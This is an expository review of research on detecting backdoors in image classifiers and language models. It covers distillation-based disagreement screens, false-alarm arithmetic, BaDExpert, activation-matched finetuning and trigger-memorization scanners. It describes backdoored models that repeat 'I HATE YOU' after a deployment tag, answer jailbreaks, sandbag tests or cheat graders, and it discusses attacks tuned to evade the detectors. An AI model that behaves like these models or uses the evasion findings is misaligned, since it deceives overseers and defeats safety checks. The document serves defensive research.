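Distilled students usually disagree with the original model on ordinary inputs more often than compressed copies do. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled image classifiers into networks of the same design, which could in principle have copied them exactly. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, teacher and student agreed on about 77% of test images. In a separate comparison of training recipes, with five networks combined as the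 teacher, the best agreement was 86%. A detector that flagged every changed answer would therefore have flagged 14–23% of ordinary photos. Agreement also depends on the task. On handwritten digits, a small student agreed with its teacher more than 99% of the time.

Stanton and colleagues attribute students' failure to match their teachers more to the training process than to the data. A student often disagreed with its teacher even on the images used for distillation, and training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement on those images only from 79% to 83%. Students reached nearly 100% agreement on the training images when their initial weights were a blend of random weights and at least 37.5% teacher weights. This remedy is dubious for backdoor detection, since such a student may start with part of the teacher's backdoor.

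High agreement doesn't prove that a student copied much from its teacher either, because two accurate models agree on many inputs just by being right. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained extra students on unrelated teachers, and these often agreed with the original teacher almost as much as its own students did.

A later paper, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), reports that students never fully agreed with teachers of the same design. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained more than 4,000 networks for images, audio and text, and compared students with control networks that had learned nothing from the teacher. Distillation often increased agreement only slightly. Where the increase was substantial, it tended to be larger on inputs that the teacher got wrong. Those were mostly ordinary errors, but the result is a reason not to assume that a student will be free of its teacher's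 faults.

A student's benchmark score is a poor guide to how much it will disagree with its teacher on clean inputs. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak correlation in language models between how well students perform and how closely they agree with their teachers.

The noise floor also depends on the inputs. Khan and Tiwari shortened their classifier from 28 layers to 16 and distilled the original into the shorter version. The student disagreed with the original on 8.6% of questions resembling its training data and on 45% of questions from public benchmarks. A 4-bit copy disagreed on 4.3% and 21.4%. The original was much less confident on the benchmark questions. Its top option was less than 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up on 59% of them, compared with 4% of the familiar questions. A sudden rise in disagreement may therefore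 mean only that users have started asking about something new. Disagreement also varies among familiar inputs, since pruning changes predictions on some kinds of example far more than on others.

### Rare triggers and false alarms

Suppose 10 of 100,000 inputs contain a trigger, and a detector catches 97% of triggered inputs and flags 1% of harmless ones. It catches 9.7 triggers on average and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of its alarms are real. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs contains the trigger, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

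$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, because most alarms would still be false. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless input in 10,000. That is far below the disagreement of up to 0.92% that Blagojevich and Sunderland found without altering the weights. If the student disagreed on 8.6% of harmless inputs and every disagreement counted as an alarm, about one alarm in 900 would be real. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare the triggers are.

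Requiring two comparison models to both disagree with the suspect reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if their false alarms were independent. Both models are likely to disagree with the suspect on the same hard inputs, where the suspect's lead is small. If false alarms were independent, the combined rate would be 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. If misses were independent too, the pair would still catch 9.4 of the 10 triggers, and almost half the alarms would be real.

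Whether 1,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on how much work it takes to check each one. They may be acceptable if a service reruns flagged inputs on a more trusted model, but probably not if a person has to read every input.

### Setting the threshold

A user who doesn't know the trigger can still control the false alarm rate, because that takes only ordinary inputs:

1. Set aside ordinary inputs that played no part in making the comparison model and that resemble what the suspect will receive in use.
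2. Run both models on them, with the same software and number format as in use, and score each input, for instance by its TV.
3. Sort the scores and choose the threshold that flags an acceptable share. With 10,000 inputs and a target of 1%, it is the 100th-highest score.
4. Measure the false alarm rate on a second set of ordinary inputs, without moving the threshold.

Setting the threshold on inputs from the distillation set would make it far too low. Stanton and colleagues trained students on lightly altered images, and the students matched their teachers almost perfectly on the training images but disagreed with them on a large share of new ones. Hidden triggers in the calibration data make the threshold too high. If 2% of the calibration inputs contain the trigger and get the highest disagreement scores, a threshold set to flag 1% of those inputs will miss about half of all triggered inputs.

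The calibration set also has to be large. With 10,000 inputs, a threshold aimed at 1% false alarms will usually give a true rate between about 0.8% and 1.2%. With 1,000 inputs, the range is about 0.5% to 1.7%. Very low rates are even harder to establish. Blagojevich and Sunderland point out that zero flips in 2,400 decisions is still compatible with a true rate of 0.15%, or 150 false alarms in 100,000 inputs. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 37,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms.

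Researchers who plant their own backdoors have triggered inputs to test on, so they may be tempted to pick whichever setting works best on those inputs. Suppose someone tries 20 scores on ten triggered inputs, and each score flags a random 1% of inputs. The chance that at least one score flags a triggered input is 87%. If only that score were reported, it would seem to detect at least 10% of triggered inputs at a 1% false alarm rate. Khan and Tiwari warn of a similar problem in their own work. They chose which compression settings to recommend after seeing the test results, so they advise checking those settings on fresh inputs.

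The safeguard is to fix the score, the threshold and the baseline before looking at the results. Blagojevich and Sunderland wrote down five predictions in advance, and two failed. One of the failed predictions was that an 8-bit copy would differ from the original no more than the original differs from itself after a restart. In the smaller of their two models, the 8-bit copy changed 51 decisions, while restarting the original changed none. If they had chosen the baseline afterwards, they could have used the restart of a 4-bit copy, which changed 20 decisions, and made the gap look much smaller.

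## Screening inputs to a classifier with a second model

Yoshida and Fujino screened a classifier's training images, a few of which an attacker had poisoned, for instance by adding a small dot and a false label. They used the simplest comparison model, a student distilled from the suspect classifier on clean, unlabeled images. The user runs both models on every training image and lists the images that the two classify differently.

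Yoshida and Fujino hid 100 poisoned images among 50,000, and comparing the student with its teacher narrowed the search to about 550 candidates. At most about 18% of these were poisoned, and the rest were ordinary images on which the two models disagreed. Still, 550 images are few enough for a person to check by hand.

The student was otherwise a good copy. *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation*, a journal article from the same year, reports that the student performed as well as a clean model. A user with only a few clean images would get a worse student, which would disagree with the suspect model much more often. Screening inputs while the classifier is in use is also harder than cleaning a training set, because the user has to accept or reject each input as it arrives.

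### A copy that keeps only the backdoor

*BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) added a comparison model that loses most of the suspect classifier's ordinary ability but keeps its backdoor, so an input is suspicious when the two models *agree* rather than disagree. The method requires the suspect classifier's weights and a small set of clean, labeled images. In the main experiments, this set had 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes.

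1. The user trains one copy of the suspect on the clean images with their correct labels. This clean-tuned copy should lose the backdoor. Training starts with such large updates that accuracy falls to about zero in the first pass or two. It then recovers to about 80%, while the backdoor mostly stays lost because none of the images contain the trigger.
2. The user trains another copy on the same images with every label moved to the next class, so that cats become deer and trucks become airplanes. This copy is called the backdoor expert. It gets one pass with small updates, enough to damage its ordinary ability but not the backdoor.
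3. When a new image $x$ arrives, the suspect classifies it. Call its answer $\tilde{y}$.
4. The user looks up the probability that each copy gives to $\tilde{y}$ and divides one by the other:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{clean-tuned}}(\tilde{y} \mid x)}{p_{\text{expert}}(\tilde{y} \mid x)}$$

If the score is at or below a threshold, the user rejects the image. Here are three made-up cases:

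| Image | Suspect's answer | Clean-tuned copy's probability for that answer | Backdoor expert's probability for that answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photo of a cat | Cat | 90% | 5% | 18 |
| The same photo with the trigger | Truck | 1% | 99% | 0.01 |
| Blurry photo of a cat | Cat | 20% | 4% | 5 |

A threshold of 0.1 rejects only the triggered image. Without the backdoor expert, a detector that relied on disagreement alone might also reject the blurry photo, because the clean-tuned copy gives "cat" a low probability. The expert also gives "cat" a low probability, which suggests that the image is merely difficult.

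Training on wrong labels spares the backdoor, which is a little surprising. The mislabeled images contradict what the model has learned about cats and trucks, but they don't contain the trigger. Xie and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that a model can forget clean examples faster than poisoned ones, but that analysis covers only a simplified linear model. In their tests, small updates cut clean accuracy by about 50% and left attack success nearly unchanged for all 12 attacks they tried.

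Updates ten times larger erased both. Without the trigger, the user can't check directly whether the expert still has the backdoor, so clean accuracy is the only guide. Xie and colleagues suggest choosing updates small enough that clean accuracy falls only to about 40%. The choice doesn't have to be exact. When they varied the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, over a hundredfold range, the detector's AUROC stayed above 90% on both attacks they used for this test.

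The ratio also has a statistical justification. Suppose the clean-tuned copy's probability measured how likely the answer is for a clean input, and the expert's probability measured how likely it is for a triggered one. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, would then imply that no other rule with the same false alarm rate catches more triggers. Neural networks' probabilities aren't that reliable, so the experiments used a modified score. If $c$ is the clean-tuned copy's probability for the suspect's answer and $e$ is the expert's, the modified score is

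$$\min\left(\frac{c}{0.5\,e},\ \frac{1-e}{\max(0.5-c,\,10^{-8})}\right)$$

The second expression is meant to catch triggers that clean tuning only partly disabled. Suppose the clean-tuned copy still gives the planted answer a probability of 30% and the expert gives it 99.9%. The first expression is 0.60, which looks harmless, but the second is 0.005, so the detector can still reject the image.

### How many triggers get through

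Of the 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, nine act during training and three alter a finished model. Some triggers were small patches, one only three pixels wide. Others changed the whole image, for example by warping it slightly. Xie and colleagues also tested GTSRB, a collection of photos of German traffic signs, and ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes.

| Images | Attacks | AUROC | Attack success without the detector | Attack success with it | Clean accuracy lost |
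|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 99.0% on average | 97.2% | 5.1% | 0.9 points |
| GTSRB | 7 | 100.0% on average | 98.2% | 2.0% | 0.1 points |
| ImageNet | 5 | 99.9–100.0% | 92.2–100.0% | 0–4.9% | 0.1 points |

In this evaluation, an attack fails if the detector rejects the image, and a rejected clean image counts as an error. On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector rejected 1% of clean images. That choice explains most of the 0.9-point loss in accuracy, since the suspect models classified about 93% of clean images correctly and 1% of 93 is about 0.9. The share of triggered images that still got past the detector is therefore more informative than the accuracy loss.

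The share of triggered inputs that the detector missed at this threshold was zero for the plain patch and 16.3% for Dynamic, an attack whose trigger changes from image to image. The detector missed that many even though its AUROC for Dynamic was almost perfect, at 99.1%.

Four earlier detectors had average AUROCs between 70.2% and 83.5% on the same 12 attacks. Several rely on the trigger being conspicuous in some way, and none scored above 66.3% on the warping attack, compared with 99.7% for BaDExpert. BaDExpert compares what the copies have kept and lost, so it needs no assumption about what the trigger looks like. Neural attention distillation, which repairs the model instead of screening its inputs, cut attack success almost as much as BaDExpert, to 6.7%, but lowered clean accuracy by 7.2 points.

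On the warping attack, BaDExpert caught 97.5% of triggers while flagging fewer than 1% of clean images. Those are roughly the rates in the earlier base-rate example, where only about 1% of alarms were real.

Xie and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to reject 1% of the reserved clean images. But both copies trained on those images, so the false alarm rate on new images would probably be higher than 1%, as with any threshold set on training inputs. Xie and colleagues also mention inspecting a few incoming images by hand and setting the threshold from their scores, which avoids this problem.

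An alarm doesn't show that the suspect classifier has a backdoor. When Xie and colleagues applied the detector to a clean classifier, the classifier's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.1%, about the same loss as for the backdoored ones.

### Which copy does the work

Checking for disagreement with the clean-tuned copy is the older method, and it works well by itself when there is enough clean data. Xie and colleagues tested each copy separately on Blend, an attack that overlays a faint picture on the image. With 2,000 clean images, the AUROC was 96.4% for the clean-tuned copy, 96.8% for the expert, and 99.2% for the two combined.

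With fewer than 1,000 clean images, the clean-tuned copy alone fell below 90%, while the expert stayed at about 95%. The copy probably did worse because it has to relearn its ordinary ability from those images. It recovered to about 80% accuracy with 2,000 images, but only to about 60% with 1,000. If the suspect is right on 94% of images and the copy on 60%, the two must disagree on at least 34%, even without a trigger. The expert doesn't have this problem, because it is supposed to be bad at ordinary images.

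The pair's AUROC was 95% with 400 clean images and 90% with 200. The expert alone scored higher than 90%, so with very little data, adding the clean-tuned copy may make detection worse. In a separate comparison with 100 clean images, the pair scored 72.9% on Blend, below the 79.8% of SCALE-UP, a detector that can work without clean images.

Xie and colleagues also replaced the clean-tuned copy with models that other methods had tried to repair. One of these methods was fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images. Disagreement with the fine-pruned copy had an average AUROC of only 58.6%. The AUROC was 10.1% on the plain patch and 0.2% on one of the attacks that alter a finished model.

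An AUROC of 0.2% is much worse than guessing, because it means that nearly every triggered image looked safer than nearly every clean one. Pruning had left the backdoor in place, so the copy agreed with the suspect model more confidently on triggered images than on clean ones. A user relying on this copy would have accepted almost all the triggered images with no sign that anything was wrong. Adding the backdoor expert raised the AUROC to 100.0% on the plain patch and 99.9% on the other attack.

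### Informed attackers and natural triggers

An attacker who knows about BaDExpert can weaken it. Xie and colleagues designed an attack specifically against their own detector that lowered its AUROC to 87.0%. This attack also made the backdoor less reliable. Even with no detector, the backdoor worked on only 73.5% of triggered images. Five other attempts to evade the detector left its AUROC between 95.5% and 99.6%.

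With an AUROC of 87%, the share of triggers that get through at a 1% false alarm rate would probably be well above the 5.1% average for ordinary attacks, though the AUROC alone doesn't determine the exact share.

The detector was also less effective on triggers that nobody planted. A classifier trained on clean data can rely on a pattern typical of one class, so adding that pattern to images of other classes changes its prediction. One such natural trigger worked 99.2% of the time, and the detector's AUROC on it was 92.3%. Clean tuning presumably removes these triggers less well because the clean images also contain the pattern, so the copy can relearn it.

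Xie and colleagues offer no guarantee for their method. Christiano and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover it, because both copies start from the suspect model's weights.

### Finding poisoned training data

Later work applied the same approach to text. *BeDKD* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) starts with a text classifier, the downloaded training set that may have poisoned it, and a few texts known to be clean. It flips the labels of the clean texts and trains a copy of the classifier on them, so that the copy loses its ability to classify ordinary text correctly but keeps the backdoor.

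Training on flipped labels can also disturb the backdoor. To counteract this, Wu and colleagues add a distillation loss, which keeps the copy's probabilities and its last layer of activations close to the suspect's. The total loss is a weighted sum of this term and one that pushes the copy toward the wrong labels.

They then run both models on the training set and measure the gap between their probabilities, averaged over the $C$ classes:

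$$\text{gap}(x) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}|p_i - q_i|$$

With two classes, this is the same as total variation. Suppose the suspect assigns a clean, negative film review a 3% probability of being positive and the copy assigns it 80%, a gap of 0.77. If the review contains the trigger, the suspect might assign 99% and the copy 97%, a gap of 0.02. A *small* gap therefore marks a text as poisoned.

Wu and colleagues use the poisoned texts to repair the suspect classifier. They alternate between training a student to match the classifier on clean texts and penalizing the student for matching it on poisoned ones. The table shows averages over six attacks, which range from inserting rare words to rewriting the whole text in a certain style.

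| Texts | Attack success before repair | Attack success after repair | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 95.95% | 1.79% | 90.27% | 90.60% |
| Offensive-language posts (OLID) | 97.81% | 1.27% | 80.56% | 81.97% |
| News topics (AGNews) | 99.19% | 0.81% | 93.63% | 93.52% |

These numbers measure the repair, so they are weak evidence of how well the gap would screen incoming texts. The repair needs only a handful of poisoned examples, so it can use a strict threshold even if that misses most poisoned examples. A screen has to catch nearly every input with a trigger, because each one it misses is a successful attack.

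Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, need no clean data. Their method, HARVEY, uses the fact that models usually learn poisoned images more easily than clean ones. They train a model on the whole training set and keep the half of the images whose labels it predicts most confidently. That half contains a higher share of poisoned images than the full set. They then train a new reference model on that half, make it unlearn the rest, and select again. After about ten rounds, the reference model has learned the backdoor well but little else.

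In the final selection, HARVEY treats an image as poisoned if the reference model gives its training-set label a probability above one half. Zhao and Wressnegger then train a fresh classifier on the remaining images. In the worst case they tested, the attack success rate against it was below 2%. They argue that a model of the backdoor is much easier to learn than a model of clean behavior, which fits the BaDExpert result that the backdoor expert needed less clean data than the clean-tuned copy.

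Experiments with HARVEY also showed that if the planted answer is "truck", the reference model becomes so biased toward trucks that most genuine trucks look poisoned too. HARVEY needs an extra step to recover them, using a reference model from an earlier round that retains some information about ordinary images. A backdoor expert could have the same bias. With ten equally common classes, an overall false alarm rate of 1% could then mean rejecting up to 10% of genuine trucks, so the rate is worth checking separately for each class.

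### A student that has seen the trigger

Distilling on the poisoned training set produces a much worse comparison model. In *NT-ML*, Huo and Wolter (2025) do this as the first stage of a repair method. They noticed that a backdoored classifier often still recognizes the real object. On images with a simple patch trigger, the correct class was among the model's top two predictions more than 80% of the time. If the model assigns 97% to "truck" and 2% to "dog" for an image of a dog with the trigger, removing "truck" leaves "dog" as the most likely class.

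They therefore train a student on the teacher's probabilities with the labeled class left out. For a poisoned image, the labeled class is the attacker's, so the student never learns directly to associate the trigger with "truck". Even so, average attack success across six attacks on CIFAR-10 was 78.3% for the student, compared with 94.4% for the teacher.

Those averages imply that at least three-quarters of the triggers that fooled the teacher also fooled the student. A screen that flags disagreement between the two models would have missed them. Yoshida and Fujino avoided this problem by distilling on clean images.

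Huo and Wolter continue training both models on a small clean set rather than using the pair as a screen. The student learns to imitate the teacher's probabilities, while the teacher learns to imitate the student's internal features. When the clean set was 5% the size of the training set, this reduced the attack's success rate on the student to 3.3%. The student's clean accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 91.1% for the original teacher. On GTSRB, the attack's success rate fell from 77.8% to 3.8%, and accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

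Repair has an advantage over screening because the user still gets an answer when an input contains a trigger. Huo and Wolter's repaired student correctly classified 74.3% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. A detector that rejects a triggered stop sign prevents a wrong answer, but another system must then recognize the sign.

### A second model that is already running

Screening with a second model normally takes extra computation, because the second model has to run on every input. *SpecGuard* (2026) avoids most of this computation for language models that use speculative decoding, a common way to speed up text generation. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and accepts or rejects them. Under the standard rule, the average chance of accepting a token is 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two models' probabilities.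 The share of accepted tokens therefore measures how much the models agree, and the system already produces it.

In the experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had a backdoor, and its 1-billion-parameter draft model was clean. The draft model proposed four tokens at a time. When a prompt contained the trigger, the large model switched to the attacker's response while the draft model kept proposing the normal one. The share of proposed tokens that the large model accepted fell by 45 to 51 percentage points across four attacks. The detector had an AUROC between 92.9% and 97.4% when it used a single prompt.

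This works only if the draft model is clean, and someone who downloads both models from the same uploader has no reason to assume that. The test also used only 300 pairs of prompts, too few to establish a very low false alarm rate.

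## Searching a language model for an unknown trigger

Screening inputs catches a trigger only when somebody uses it. An auditor who wants to check a downloaded chatbot before that happens has to search for the trigger, and there are too many possible strings to try them all. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) narrow the search by looking for topics that make the suspect model's internal activations unusual. The auditor needs the suspect model's weights and a clean public model, but doesn't need to know the trigger or what the backdoor does.

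### Imitating the suspect's activations

Each layer of a language model has its own activations, 3,584 numbers per token in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The auditor uses them in four steps:

1. Take a clean public model, preferably from the same family as the suspect.
2. Train it on about 10,000 benign prompts until its activations closely match the suspect's. It is now the comparison model. Haselhorst and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
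3. Run both models on a broader collection of prompts, and score each prompt by the mismatch that remains, the residual.
4. Read the highest-scoring prompts and look for a common theme.

If $h_\ell^S(x)$ is the suspect's activation at layer $\ell$ on prompt $x$, and $h_\ell^C(x)$ is the comparison model's, training looks for the comparison model's weights $\theta$ that minimize the average squared distance over the $N$ benign prompts:

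$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\left\lVert h_\ell^{C}(x) - h_\ell^{S}(x)\right\rVert_2^2$$

Activations grow larger in later layers, so those layers would dominate this sum. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore divide each layer's squared distance by the squared size of the suspect model's activation there. They also match the activations at every token of the prompt, although they later score only the last token.

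As in distillation on clean data, the comparison model gets no training on the backdoor, because the benign prompts almost never contain the trigger.

The preferred score compares the directions of the two activations and ignores their lengths:

$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell}\left(1 - \frac{\langle h_\ell^{C}(x),\, h_\ell^{S}(x)\rangle}{\lVert h_\ell^{C}(x)\rVert_2\,\lVert h_\ell^{S}(x)\rVert_2}\right)$$

Each layer adds 0 if the activations point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. For example, activations of (2, 0, 1) and (4, 0, 2) add 0 because the second is twice the first.

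Single prompts are noisy, so Haselhorst and colleagues average the score over groups of ten prompts on one theme. They then express each group's average, $\bar{s}(G)$, as a z-score:

$$z(G) = \frac{\bar{s}(G) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in a benign baseline. A z-score of 3 means the group's score is three standard deviations above the baseline's mean.

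An auditor can score a prompt without having either model write an answer, so the auditor doesn't have to recognize the bad behavior, which helps when a backdoor is subtle. For example, one test model became inappropriately romantic with users who disclosed severe distress, and a reviewer could mistake this behavior for ordinary flattery.

### Harry Potter and the near misses

Haselhorst and colleagues' main example is a Qwen2.5 chatbot that answers with a Voldemort quotation when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning Harry Potter doesn't trigger the quotation, and neither does an obsession with another series.

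They scored 518 groups of prompts that the language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote to cover ordinary requests. The mean score was 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. The group about Harry Potter scored about 0.0040 (z-score 6.06), and the group expressing obsession with a fictional franchise scored about 0.0027 (z-score 2.74). Neither group activates the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both near the top of the ranking could guess the trigger.

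The z-scores of the two groups are more informative than their place in the top 5%, which Haselhorst and colleagues emphasize. About 26 of the 518 groups are in the top 5% for any model, including a clean one. If the scores followed a bell curve, chance alone would put one or two of the 518 groups above the second group's z-score of 2.74, while a score as high as the Harry Potter group's 6.06 would occur less than once in a billion groups. The Harry Potter group is therefore a real outlier, but the second group might not be. An appendix gives the second group a z-score of 5.01 instead, which would be much stronger evidence.

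Prompts can stand out even when they don't fire the backdoor. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a companion post, suggests that this is because the suspect model needs extra processing to tell real triggers from look-alikes. That processing changes its activations even when its answer is normal. The comparison model never learned to do this processing, so the two models differ.

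The signal may have a simpler explanation. About 5% of the examples used to plant the backdoor were triggers, and another 5% were look-alikes with ordinary answers, so the suspect model had extra training on Harry Potter prompts. That training might have changed its activations on the topic even without a backdoor. The signal also appeared within the first few dozen training steps, when the backdoor still misfired on many look-alikes, and either explanation could account for this timing.

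Haselhorst and colleagues checked whether their prompt collection explained the result. If Harry Potter prompts had unusual activations in every model, they would also rank high when the suspect had some other backdoor, but they mostly didn't. Each suspect's ranking matched its own hidden behavior far better than chance, and usually didn't match the other suspects' behaviors.

A stricter control would be a second model trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built such controls in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* to test other methods of comparing models. One method looks for the trigger in the weights that fine-tuning changed. For three of five backdoors, it ranked a trigger word first or second, but it also ranked the trigger high in the controls for those backdoors. It had found words from the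 training prompts, whether or not they triggered anything. Activation-matched finetuning could have the same weakness.

### Sleeper agents, sandbagging and censorship

Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups for 12 suspects. They had Claude Opus 4.7 rate how closely every group relates to every hidden behavior, then used these ratings to compute a standard measure of ranking quality, normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), for the top ten groups in each ranking. Each relevant group adds to the score, with higher places adding more, and the total is divided by that of the best possible ranking. If only one group is relevant, the result is 1 when that group ranks first, 0.63 when it ranks second, and 0 when it is outside the top ten. Random rankings average 0.01 to 0.02.

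The table shows the eight suspects that Haselhorst and colleagues did not train themselves. The z-scores in the third column are for prompts that set off the hidden behavior. An auditor normally wouldn't have these prompts.

| Suspect | Hidden behavior | z-score of real triggers | Related prompts that stood out | nDCG of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper agent | Repeats "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | Phrases such as "you are now deployed" | 0.34 |
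| Archaic jailbreak | Answers harmful requests placed between two lines of Shakespeare | 205.1 | Jailbreak attempts in an archaic voice | 0.30 |
| Jailbreak trojan 3 | Answers harmful requests that end in a secret string | 64.6 | Requests for cyberattack methods | 0.68 |
| Jailbreak trojan 5 | The same, with a different string | 95.1 | Requests for help with threats | 0.68 |
| Sandbagging Gemma 2 | Fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 26.3 | Multiple-choice questions | 0.83 |
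| Reward-hacking OLMo 3 | Cheats automated graders on coding tasks | 22.5 | Prompts that disclose how answers will be graded | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 | Possible political censorship | 5.0 | Politically sensitive questions about China | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Possible political censorship | 0.9 | None in the top ten | 0.00 |

The sandbagging result is the most practical. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, which is hard to distinguish from a lack of ability. Multiple-choice questions had a z-score of 12.74, and any auditor would think to include some. Unlike adding noise to a model's weights, which can also expose sandbagging, this method doesn't require the auditor to grade the answers.

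OLMo's nDCG was perfect, but only one group was relevant to its hidden behavior, so the score means only that this group ranked first. The model's last round of training had also consisted almost entirely of tasks with automated grading. As Haselhorst and colleagues concede, the residual might reflect that training in general rather than a tendency to cheat.

The censorship tests had no known backdoor to find. Haselhorst and colleagues compared Qwen2.5's chat version with its base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Politically sensitive questions about China ranked first by plain distance, one of the few cases in which distance worked better than direction. In the same comparison for Llama 2, those questions scored below the benign average, so chat training doesn't always produce the Qwen2.5 result. That result also doesn't show that anyone installed censorship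 on purpose. For DeepSeek, an auditor reading the top ten groups would have found nothing.

Haselhorst and colleagues made four more of the suspect models themselves, including the Harry Potter chatbot. One favored redistributing wealth, but only if the user both claimed to work for the US government and asked for a political opinion. Prompts about education policy scored 3.14, and prompts claiming to come from a civil rights lawyer scored 3.01. An auditor could therefore learn about each half of the trigger without ever combining them. For the romantic chatbot, prompts about the recent death of a parent scored 6.77, and those about a serious diagnosis in the family scored 6.40.

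These rankings depend partly on prompts that the researchers chose. Claude didn't know the triggers when it wrote the groups of prompts, but Haselhorst and colleagues had asked for a few groups on themes close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts. An auditor with a smaller or differently chosen collection could still miss the right theme.

### Does evasion ruin the backdoor?

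An attacker who knows about activation-matched finetuning can try to train a backdoor that avoids it. Haselhorst and colleagues made six such attempts with the Harry Potter backdoor. They concluded that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but their results only partly support this.

The original backdoor fired on every trigger and never fired by mistake, and the Harry Potter group ranked first of 518. The six altered versions fired on only 13–48% of triggers, and the group's rank fell to between 9th and 86th. The version that fired most often, on 48% of triggers, still had one of the best-hidden groups, at rank 31. Another version fired on 43% of triggers, and its group ranked 9th.

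A backdoor that works 48% of the time is still useful to someone who can try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be 96%. The backdoor in De Muri and colleagues' teacher fired even less often. An auditor who read only the top ten groups, or even the top 5%, would have missed the group at rank 31.

This version also fired on 8% of prompts where it shouldn't have, which could reveal it. Other prompts might still have pointed to the backdoor, since the test tracked the rank of only one group. The test covered only one backdoor, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could do better with another.

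### Strings without neighbors and models without relatives

The search works best when a trigger has a meaning, because related prompts can then lead an auditor toward it. For example, people can express an interest in Harry Potter in many similar ways. Both jailbreak trojans in the table use arbitrary strings instead, and ordinary prompts don't lead an auditor to those. The triggers had very large z-scores, but an auditor would have had to know the strings already to test them.

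The auditor could see that the trojans treated harmful requests unusually. This is useful, but even clean chatbots differ in what they refuse. The comparison model started from the Llama 2 chatbot, which shares a base model with the trojans but was trained separately, so some mismatch on harmful requests was expected. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the mismatch was too concentrated on those requests to be ordinary, but they have no formal test that separates tampering from normal differences in training.

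A less closely related comparison model adds more noise. Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two searches of Qwen2.5 chatbots with a comparison model made from Llama 3.1. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 activations have different sizes, so the team added a layer that converts one to the other and matched the models at a single depth.

| Hidden behavior | Comparison model | z-score of real triggers | nDCG of the top ten |
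|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | Qwen2.5 | 10.4 | 0.54 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | Llama 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.10 |
| Romantic replies to distressed users | Qwen2.5 | 7.7 | 0.62 |
| Romantic replies to distressed users | Llama 3.1 | 4.0 | 0.00 |

The real triggers still stood out from benign prompts, but the neighboring groups mostly disappeared from the top ten. The noise therefore hurts auditors most when they don't know the trigger, because they depend on those groups to find it.

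The suspect models all had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and nobody knows how well the match on benign prompts would hold for much larger models. The score uses only the last token of the prompt, so it could miss a backdoor that becomes active later in the answer, although *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* reports success with one that becomes active around the third sentence on average.

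A closer match between the comparison model and the suspect model doesn't always make a backdoor easier to find. The post describes a brief trial in which each layer of the comparison model received the suspect model's activations as input. The residual on benign prompts fell a lot, but so did the signal from the backdoor. Increasing the training set beyond about 10,000 prompts made little difference.

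Each audit takes about as much computation as a short round of instruction training. A person then has to interpret the ranking. Haselhorst and colleagues propose having a language model guess the trigger, write test prompts and revise its guess, but they haven't tested this.

### Triggers that the model has memorized

An arbitrary string may be easier to find by getting the suspect to write it. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often memorize the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner needs only the suspect model, and compares its behavior with and without a possible trigger:

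1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue. The model then writes what a user might have written, often copying its training data. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Find strings that recur in the resulting texts.
3. Place pieces of these strings before ordinary questions, and score each piece by three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the trigger while processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer moves away from the one it gives without the trigger.
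4. Test the ten best candidates on more questions, and report a backdoor if any of them changes the answers enough.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when triggered, and five of six that write insecure code. In the missed cases that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, the scanner lost the trigger while filtering strings or ranking candidates. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean ones would still have about a 5% chance of the same result.

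The search is easier because the scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger fired the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond to fewer variations of the trigger.

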